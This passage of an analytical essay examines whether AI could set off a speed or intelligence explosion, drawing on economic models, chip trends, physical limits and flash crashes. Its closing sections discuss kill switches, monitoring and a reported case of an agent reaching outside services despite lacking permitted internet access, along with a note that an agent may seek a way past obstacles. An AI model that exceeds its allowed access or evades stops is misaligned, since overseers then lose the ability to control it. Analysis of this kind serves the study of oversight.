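- φ describes whether further improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. Above 1, each percentage improvement takes less effort than the last, and below 1 it takes more.
- λ is the penalty for working in parallel, and θ sets the overall pace, as in the economists' equation earlier.

The shape of F depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same, assuming the two start out equally important.

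| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Most that unlimited labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

At σ = 0.5, F is the same formula as Amdahl's law, with half of the job sped up and half left alone. For any σ below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping. A software intelligence explosion would then require φ to be above 1, in which case a constant number of human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ is above 1, meaning that extra effort adds up faster than new ideas become harder to find. They consider this possible.

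To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company responds to cheaper computing by buying much more of it per employee, computing and researchers are good substitutes. Their 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, gave a σ of 2.58, which means clever researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

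Their other estimate accounts for the growing scale of experiments. Leading models have grown so much that an experiment near full scale now needs far more computing power than it did in 2014. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power in the equation with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, no amount of thinking can make up for a missing experiment.

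So the same companies and years support either conclusion, depending on whether a chip or an experiment is the right unit. The second estimate is more realistic in principle, because a result from a tiny model doesn't always hold for a large one, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments has never changed. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain the close fit.

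The first estimate also has problems. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements. The period also ends before AI did much of the research. The experience of four companies that hired a few hundred people at a time may be a poor guide to what happens when a company suddenly has the equivalent of a million researchers.

Neither version of the equation distinguishes faster researchers from more researchers, so one who thinks 100 times as fast counts as 100. Both versions also leave out the time an experiment takes. If a training run lasts three months, a company with twice as many chips might be able to run two at once, but both would still take three months. This fixed delay, like the one in the chip example, would remain even if labour and computing power were excellent substitutes.

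The best way around both limits is to learn more from smaller experiments, which use less compute and usually finish sooner. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a number, x. If researchers can reliably predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the company has enough compute for 1,000 times as many experiments. A constant x doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, because it helps every generation equally. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI researchers would be no better at such predictions than people are. If each generation were better than the last, x would keep rising and the shortage of experiments would ease without any new chips.

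*AI 2027* makes the same bet when it expects AI to choose better experiments, and the bet depends more on judgement than on speed. A researcher with better judgement would need less computing, while one who was only faster would use up the company's computing budget sooner and then wait.

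## Are faster machines now producing still faster machines?

In a speed explosion, each generation of AI makes the next one think faster. Engineers can speed up a language model by improving its serving software, which runs the finished model on its chips. They can also train a smaller or more efficient model that does the same job with less computation per token, or design chips that move data faster. Building more chip factories helps less, because it mostly adds chips rather than making them faster. AI could in principle take over all of this work.

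### How long each round takes

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the work into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and everything else that isn't hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, and ASML, which builds the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories. Each round of every loop includes a delay that faster thinking doesn't remove.

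| Way to speed up a model | Feedback loop | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Better serving software | Software | Probably days or weeks, with no new model to train |
| Smaller or more efficient models | Software | About three months to train a leading model |
| Better chips | Chip technology | Weeks to start printing a new design, and about a year to print as many chips as already exist |
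| More chip factories | Chip production | Years |

The delay for serving software is a guess based on the remark that developers could make and test some improvements to a finished model in a day. The one-year figure for chips comes from Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which was doubling about every 12 months. A company that only wanted its own machine researchers to think faster would need far fewer chips, so it could get them sooner. New technology that changes the factories takes many months to install.

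Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. They expect chip research to follow, because it depends more on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Factory work would come last because robotics has progressed slowly. They also expect AI to shorten the delays as it improves. But training a model takes months, which is one reason they think AI is very unlikely to go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, which Bostrom's 2014 book called a fast takeoff.

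A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. This is the same threshold as in Yudkowsky's series, where each doubling has to take less than twice as much thinking as the one before. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for every doubling of thinking, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the true value could be above or below the threshold of 1. Assuming that AI already does all the work and that regulation and conflict don't interfere, they put the chance that a loop would accelerate by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

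These are chances of faster progress, and all three loops could accelerate without any machine thinking faster than it does now. The scheme sorts improvements by what AI improves and measures them all in "effective compute", the amount of computing that would give the same result with older software. A tenfold gain in effective compute might let a company run the same model ten times as fast, run ten copies of it, or train a better one. Davidson and colleagues compare one effect of extra computing to having more researchers.

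### When AI has sped up AI

AI has already made some of these improvements. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests pick out the ones that work. It made a core routine for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that the routine had taken only about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a future Google AI chip, a small step in the chip technology loop.

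OpenAI's models have worked on the software that runs them, which is closer to a speed loop. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its own kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. This and other kernel work cut the cost of serving the models by 20%.

Sol also improved its own draft model, the small model that predicts the next few tokens for the large one to check. It ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's design, started the training and intervened when hardware failed. The new draft model increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

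OpenAI doesn't report either gain in tokens per second. The company says its primary objective is to serve more tokens with the same hardware while preserving the response times users expect, so much of the benefit probably went into serving more people. A 20% cut in cost buys 25% more tokens for the same money. Even if both gains had gone entirely into speed and multiplied together, replies would have arrived only about 1.44 times as fast, which is roughly half a doubling.

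Small gains could still produce a speed explosion if they continued. Suppose a model always needs the same amount of thinking to make itself 15% faster. Each round then takes 13% less calendar time than the last, and infinitely many rounds together take only 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first round took two months, all of them would take about 15 months.

Serving software can't keep improving like that, because it can only get closer to the chip's limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, compared its estimate of the output of Nvidia's GB300 chip with the real output when running the model Kimi K3. The real output was about half the estimate, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On that evidence, better software might double the chip's output, but further gains would need a better chip. Sol's hundreds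 of experiments also took computing time, which faster token generation would not have shortened much.

Test results can make the gains look far larger. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* cites an Anthropic essay in which Claude's speed-up on one kernel-optimisation task rose from about 3 times to 52 times in under a year. A score like this depends on how slow the original program was, and engineers have usually already tuned the kernels of a commercial service. The essay also reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase and that a typical engineer merges eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. These figures measure how much code the company produces, not how much faster its models run.

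### Has output speed risen?

If AI were making itself think much faster, leading models should be getting much faster, but their standard services are not.

| Date | Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A leading model, by Erdil's estimate | about 50 |
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek's models, on average | 20 to 22 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard service | about 54 |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 49 |

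The comparison is rough because Erdil calculated the 2024 figure from the properties of a chip, and the other figures come from companies that measure speed in different ways. A strong trend would still be visible. If output speed had doubled every two years since January 2024, without any explosion, leading models would have reached about 125 tokens per second by September 2026.

OpenAI's Ultrafast service is an exception. It runs at up to 750 tokens per second, 15 times as fast as Erdil's estimate, which amounts to a doubling about every eight months. But most of that gain came in a single jump, when OpenAI put the model on Cerebras's chips, a different kind of hardware, so it is weak evidence that faster machines are producing still faster ones.

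Output speed also doesn't reflect every gain. GPT-6 Astra finishes computer-use tasks sooner than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it writes no faster. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 to do more work with each token.

Chips improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, and companies may have used the gains for larger models, longer reasoning and more copies. The evidence is stronger for some of these uses than for others.

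The commercial incentive is strongest for running more copies of an AI. OpenAI had a billion active users and more than two million business customers by July 2026, and says demand is growing faster than its capacity. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's GB300 can handle eight times as many requests at once as the older H200. When customers are waiting, an operator with such a chip usually earns more by serving more of them than by speeding up each reply.

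There is also good evidence that longer reasoning helps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares models that reason in writing before they answer with models that don't. On three of its four measures, the pattern that best fit the data was a one-off jump for the reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Over the same few months, companies also began using more computing per answer and more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, so Epoch can't attribute the gains to reasoning alone. But longer reasoning uses more tokens, so it can cancel out the speed gained from a faster chip.

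Larger models explain less, at least until late 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at this than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Prediction scores don't reveal a model's size, but much larger models would normally score better. The scores have improved again since GPT-5.3, so size may have mattered more in 2026.

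### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Ordinary computer processors stopped getting much faster long before language models existed. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 billion clock cycles per second in 2004 and about 6 billion in 2024. If clock speeds had doubled every two years, they would have risen about a thousandfold over that period.

Heat was the main reason clock speeds stopped rising quickly. A chip's power use rises with the clock speed and with the square of the voltage. For decades, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so they could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. By the mid-2000s they could not lower the voltage much further, because small transistors leak current. Manufacturers used the additional transistors to build more processor cores instead, which gave computers more parallel capacity but little more serial speed.

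The stall undermined the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, and by 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to play much part in an intelligence explosion. Intel had kept building factories, but serial speeds had barely increased since 2004. A 2008 processor could carry out almost as many sequential steps per day as a 2013 one.

He also expected better algorithms to matter more than better chips. A new chip factory is a slow investment, so he thought an AI would turn to one only after running out of other ways to improve itself.

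Yudkowsky still thought it "extremely plausible" that the first AI systems would waste a huge number of serial steps, so better algorithms or more hardware could make them think much faster, though perhaps only once. Training GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through each task is a modest example of removing such waste.

Yudkowsky also considered a case in which the first advanced AI already uses a large share of the world's computing power and still thinks slowly. Nobody could speed it up quickly by adding chips. But an AI that was slow on so much hardware would probably have inefficient algorithms, leaving more room to improve them. He therefore doubted that building a slow AI on purpose would give people more time to react, though he was unsure.

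So far, he has been right about hardware. Chips have contributed enormously to AI since 2013, but mainly by doing more work in parallel.

### What is accelerating

The clearest recent acceleration is in how quickly AI models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment concerns the quality of the models, and its main evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

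Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, also with wide uncertainty. If that share applies to the index, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been only about 1.2 times the old one.

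This is good evidence that AI now helps make better AI, which is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. It is not evidence of a speed explosion, because a model that scores higher may think no faster than its predecessor. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists records of inference efficiency, meaning how cheaply or quickly finished models run, among the evidence METR saw. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

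Anthropic's staff reported much bigger gains than METR found. In informal polls and interviews, people who used the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. Even if the answers were accurate, Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would go only twice as fast if the twelvefold gain applied to just over half of it.

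An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, applied similar reasoning to a smaller speed-up. It estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the researchers' work, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The rest comes from bigger training runs and more data. METR's own team had thought carefully about these limits and had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its finding surprised them.

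The index could mislead in either direction. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on work that is harder to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no serious obstacle to progress in the next 12 months but was not confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. At the time, AI was mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers and made few fully independent contributions.

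Progress can also accelerate without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a similar index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when AI did much less of the research than it does now. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. A new method can raise the pace of progress once, whereas a feedback loop should keep raising it, and one year of data from one company isn't enough to tell which is happening. More recently, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, that is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

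#### Better algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also describes progress in quality. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

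Kaplan was responding to a proposal that AI companies use pretraining loss to decide when to slow down. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
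|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o1 and o3 are far more capable. The main difference is that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but still scores below both reasoning models. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 therefore came partly from adding serial steps to each answer, which makes a model more capable but slower.

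#### More chips

Epoch AI's figures on computing capacity measure quantity. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

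Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. The estimate, from Epoch, is based on how many requests a chip can handle at once when each one has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. A chip can score higher on this measure without finishing any single request sooner.

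These numbers are very large, but growth isn't accelerating. If AI were driving a loop in which faster chips led to still faster chips, doubling times should be getting shorter. Instead, new capacity grew faster in 2023 than it has since. Epoch also expects agent capacity to grow more slowly, partly because it estimates that Nvidia's next generation of chips will handle only about 2.2 times as many requests as the GB300, whereas the GB300 handles eight times as many as the H200.

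Growth in quality and quantity can still greatly increase the total amount of thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, the efficiency of training algorithms 3-fold, and the benefit of later improvements to a trained model another 3-fold. Together, these have the same effect as making training runs more than 30 times as large every year. The paper's forecast that AI will transform research rests on this growth and doesn't require individual machines to think faster than they do now.

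### How fast could one chain of thought become?

Yudkowsky's original argument also depends on machines starting far below the maximum possible speed. The most basic limit is that no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second.

In Erdil's model, a language model does about 200 multiplications one after another to produce each token. If a signal has to cross the machine once per multiplication, the crossing time limits output speed even with instantaneous arithmetic.

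| Distance a signal crosses at each step | Travel time at the speed of light | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 centimetres, about the width of a chip | 0.1 billionths of a second | 50 million |
| 30 centimetres, the width of a silicon wafer | 1 billionth of a second | 5 million |
| 300 metres, a large data centre | 1 millionth of a second | 5,000 |

At 50 tokens per second, a model writes nearly 20 times as fast as an advanced typist at 120 words per minute. Relative to that typist, k could reach about two million for the wafer but only about 2,000 for the data centre. Practical limits are much lower because real signals travel slower than light in a vacuum, and arithmetic and memory also take time. A model with fewer steps per token would have a higher limit.

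Size therefore limits speed. A model that needs a whole building of chips to produce each token will take longer per token than one that fits on a wafer, however good the chips are. The same limit applies to what Hutter calls an outward explosion, in which computers spread through more and more matter. This would add huge amounts of parallel capacity, but a single chain of thought that had to use all of it would slow down as the machine grew.

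Packing circuits closer together shortens the distances but makes heat harder to remove. Chips can avoid this problem by using less energy per operation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the existing kind of chip technology could improve about a hundredfold, and that chips could improve about a millionfold in total before approaching Landauer's limit. That limit is the least energy a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further improvement.

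A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would not necessarily make thinking a million times faster. Designers could use it to run each circuit faster until heat became a problem again, or to run a million times as many circuits at the old speed. Since 2004, they have mostly used efficiency gains to run more circuits.

Chalmers bases his ceiling on relativity, which limits signals to the speed of light, and on quantum mechanics, which limits how fast a system can change state. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a state fully distinguishable from the first, where h is Planck's constant. A component with one electronvolt, roughly the energy of an electron in a small electronic circuit, could therefore change state at most about 10^15 times a second, about a million times as often as the clock in a modern AI chip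 ticks. More energy would allow faster changes but would produce more heat unless the computer could recover that energy.

An inward explosion, Hutter's term for a fixed amount of matter becoming an ever more efficient computer, would eventually run into physical limits like these. Current AI systems run far below those limits. Cerebras's CS-4 already runs a small model about 80 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol's standard service, so physical limits do not explain why leading models run at about 50 tokens per second.

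## What happens when machines act faster than people can follow?

A machine can act before people can respond without being near any physical limit. Trading programs on stock exchanges have done so for about twenty years, though they do very little thinking. How much this matters depends on who has to respond, because a person can press a button in a fraction of a second but a government may need months.

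### How long people take to respond

A person can press a button about a fifth of a second after a light comes on. Understanding a situation takes longer. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) say in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, people need at least a second to notice a cue and physically react.

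People can take hours to judge an alert and act on it. In September 2026, a reviewer at OpenAI saw an alert about an AI agent three minutes after the monitoring system raised it, according to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026). OpenAI did not stop the agent until two and a half hours after the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had given its staff 30 minutes to clear an alert and expected them to pause the activity if they could not.

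Governments can take months just to establish the facts. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market crashed and largely recovered within 36 minutes. Regulators released preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

| Response | Clock time | Subjective time for a machine with k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button when a light comes on | about 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds |
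| See that one's king is in checkmate | 0.65 seconds | about 1 minute |
| Notice a danger and react to it | about 1 second | 100 seconds |
| Pick up an alert at OpenAI | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| Clear an alert within OpenAI's deadline | 30 minutes | about 2 days |
| Stop OpenAI's agent after the alert | 2.5 hours | about 10 days |
| Publish preliminary findings on the crash | 12 days | 3.3 years |
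| Publish final findings | 147 days | 40 years |

Leading models come close to a k of 100 only on long tasks, so the first few rows matter more for simple programs than for language models.

Machines can act too fast for individuals to respond and still leave institutions time to adapt. If a share price collapses and recovers in half a second, no human trader can step in, but the exchange still has months to change its rules before such crashes do much harm.

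Change can also be slow enough for individuals to follow but too fast for regulators. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes a scenario between no explosion and a very fast one, in which AI speeds up the whole economy. He cites Hanson's prediction that the world economy would take between a month and a year to double, and says this would give "humans some chance to react". Individuals would have time to read the news and change their plans. But if regulators took 147 days to explain an event, an economy that doubled every month would be about 30 times as large by the time they finished. With a doubling time of a year, it would be only about a third larger. Yudkowsky's remark is therefore much too optimistic for the fast end of the range, though it is reasonable for the slow end.

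Fermi's reactor shows how a longer doubling time gives people control. The team shut it down after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings. If the reactor had not depended on delayed neutrons, the same 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. Someone might have reacted in that time, but the team could not have discussed whether to shut it down.

### Taking turns or moving at any moment

In chess, the players take turns, so a faster player can think more deeply about each move but can't make more moves than the opponent. In a stock market or a fight, either side can act at any moment. The faster side can then also make more moves, and each move can improve its position for the next.

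Suppose two players start with 100 points each, and every move adds 5% to the score of the player who makes it. The slow player needs an hour to think of a move, and the fast player six minutes. If they have to take turns, the fast player uses the spare time to find slightly better moves, worth 6% each. The table shows their scores after ten hours.

| Rules | Slow player | Fast player | Ratio of scores |
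|---|---|---|---|
| One move each per hour | 10 moves, 163 points | 10 moves, 179 points | 1.1 |
| Move at any moment | 10 moves, 163 points | 100 moves, 13,150 points | 81 |
| Move at any moment, but wait an hour after each move | 5 moves, 128 points | 9 moves, 155 points | 1.2 |

When the players can move at any moment, the fast player can play badly and still finish ahead. If each of its moves added only 1%, it would still finish with 270 points. It would fall behind only if each move added less than about 0.5%.

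Most of the fast player's lead comes from compounding. If each move added five points instead of 5%, the scores would be 150 and 600, a ratio of four. If each move takes an hour to take effect, as an experiment or a delivery might, the fast player has almost no advantage.

The example leaves out how one player's moves affect the other. For instance, when both players want the last shares on sale at a good price, the faster one gets them and the slower one has to pay more.

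### The flash crash

Automated trading is the best-studied case of machines competing at speeds that people can't match. The staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two US agencies that regulate futures and shares, wrote the official account of the crash of 6 May 2010, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes its main findings.

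At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the contracts at first. They then traded heavily with each other, exchanging more than 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds but increasing their holdings by only about 200, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program could not distinguish this trading from real demand, so it sold faster as volume rose.

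By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Individual shares also fell. Over 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. They found that these traders were much more likely than traditional market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, to take the last 100 contracts at a given price just before the price moved. Slower traders who wanted the same contracts then had to accept a worse price. Kirilenko's team couldn't measure how much this cost the market makers, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after the team published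 its first results.

The role of the selling program is disputed. The market-data company Nanex found that the program waited for buyers instead of pushing the price down, and did most of its selling after the market reached its lowest point (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012, *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*). Official figures are consistent with that timing, since the program had sold only 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. Nanex instead blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in data feeds.

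### Price swings too fast for people

Johnson and colleagues studied much smaller and faster events. Their data covered many US shares from January 2006 to February 2011, according to *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release on the final version of the study. They found 18,520 events, or about 14 per trading day, in which a share's price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. Two of their examples took 25 milliseconds each.

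Events that lasted longer than about a second followed a power law, the same mathematical pattern of large and small moves that prices show over longer periods. Crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds did not fit the pattern. Johnson and colleagues concluded that only machines influence prices during these shorter events, while people still have some influence during longer ones.

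Johnson and his colleagues explain the change with a model in which traders look for patterns in the last m price movements, each either up or down, and choose from 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. Programs that act within milliseconds have to be simple, so they use a short history. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 1,000 programs would average more than 60 per strategy. Many programs then buy or sell at the same moment, and the price jumps. Johnson called such a group a "cyber mob".

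Golub and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the market's rules. They examined 5,140 of these events from four volatile months and traced 68% of them to a single type of order, the intermarket sweep order. Regulations protect only the best price on each exchange, so once a trader has sent orders to trade at those prices, a sweep order can run through worse and worse offers on one exchange even when better ones remain elsewhere.

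*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) found 5,529 mini flash crashes in the shares of large US companies in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, one large order moved the price by at least 0.5%, and a person could have placed that order. The researchers' data recorded times only to the nearest second, so they had to guess how trades were spaced within each second.

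In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) used much more precise data for 100 heavily traded shares. They think the main cause is a brief shortage of offers to buy or sell, often because traders have just cancelled theirs. Any trader, human or machine, can cancel an offer or place the order that then moves the price.

These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that crowds of similar programs cause most of the events, but whatever their cause, the events are very short. The ones Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds on average, so even if a person started one, nobody else could have stepped in before it ended.

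The effects are also often brief. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of prices had almost recovered after a single trade, but about 30% had regained less than a fifth of the change even after dozens of trades. A trader who sold at the bottom lost money whether or not the price recovered.

### Trading halts

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, to give people time to reconsider. The halt that mattered on 6 May 2010 lasted only five seconds. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading at 2:45:28, and when trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to rise.

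Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to work out what is going on, but it is a very long time for a trading program. During the pause, nobody could gain by trading ahead of everyone else, and new offers to buy had time to arrive. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend following such pauses with an auction, so that fast and slow traders have to submit their offers together.

It is hard to tell how much the pause achieved. The price turned when the pause came, but many smaller crashes reverse without any halt, so it might have recovered anyway. CME Group, which owns the exchange, told Congress that the E-mini stopped falling when the pause began, while the stock market reached its lows later. Trading continued in other markets, where many of the most absurd trades took place.

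Regulators later limited how far a share's price could move in a short time, but small crashes continued. Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though a third of the 2021 total came on one day, 28 January, mostly in the shares of American Airlines. These counts show that traders still regularly face price moves they can't react to. They aren't evidence that the rules failed, because a limit meant to stop a share from losing most of its value will rarely prevent a move of 0.8%.

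### Stopping an AI agent

An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers. OpenAI has built a similar checkpoint for its own research. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the software that runs a model must check with a central system, Control Room, before it generates output. Control Room blocks the output if someone has ordered the job to stop.

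This design doesn't rely on the model to obey. Yudkowsky points out that a rational agent may look for a way past an obstacle, unlike a heap of uranium, which won't try to push a control rod back out.

OpenAI says a job stops making progress within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the order. This delay exists because the system stores permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

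At 750 tokens per second, the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service, one agent could write about 26,000 tokens, or nearly 20,000 words, in 35 seconds. At the more usual 50 tokens per second, it could write 1,750 tokens. The number of actions an agent could take also depends on how often it has to wait. If each action takes 200 tokens, the Ultrafast agent could take about 130 actions in 35 seconds without waiting, but only about 15 if it had to wait two seconds after each one for a website to respond. With the same waits, the slower agent could take about six. A thousand agents running at once could write a thousand times as many tokens and take a thousand times as many actions.

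The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In the September case, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access had reached a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. Infobae gives the times:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first reply from outside | – |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises its highest alert | 12 |
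| 10:05 | A reviewer sees the alert | 3 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | 149 |

An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed, and OpenAI said the failure led to confusion about whether anyone should stop the run. More than 90% of the 164 minutes passed after a person had seen the alert. Control Room would have made the final step quicker, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether to stop the run. The agent did little harm, since it sent the chatbot only 19 messages, and the first asked for the capital of France. At 50 tokens per second, it had time to write nearly half a million tokens in those 164 minutes.

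### Other ways to keep up

People can slow a machine down in advance. In the numerical example, a limit of one move per hour would cut the fast player's advantage from 81 times to 1.1 times. OpenAI goes further with its most advanced models by training them without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The advantage of such a restriction is that nobody has to react in time for it to work.

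Companies pay for fast agents because they want the work done quickly, so a company that limits its agents becomes slower than a competitor that doesn't. Kirilenko and colleagues also warn that limits on high-frequency traders would raise costs for everyone else, especially the investors with the least technology. Restrictions can also fail, as OpenAI's network controls did in September.

Fast machines can also monitor other fast machines. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. But a fast monitor can still miss things. When OpenAI looked back after the September incident, it found other agents that had reached outside services, and its monitoring system had underrated the seriousness of some of those cases, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă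 activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI also says good monitoring depends on how clearly a model's reasoning and actions show what it is doing.

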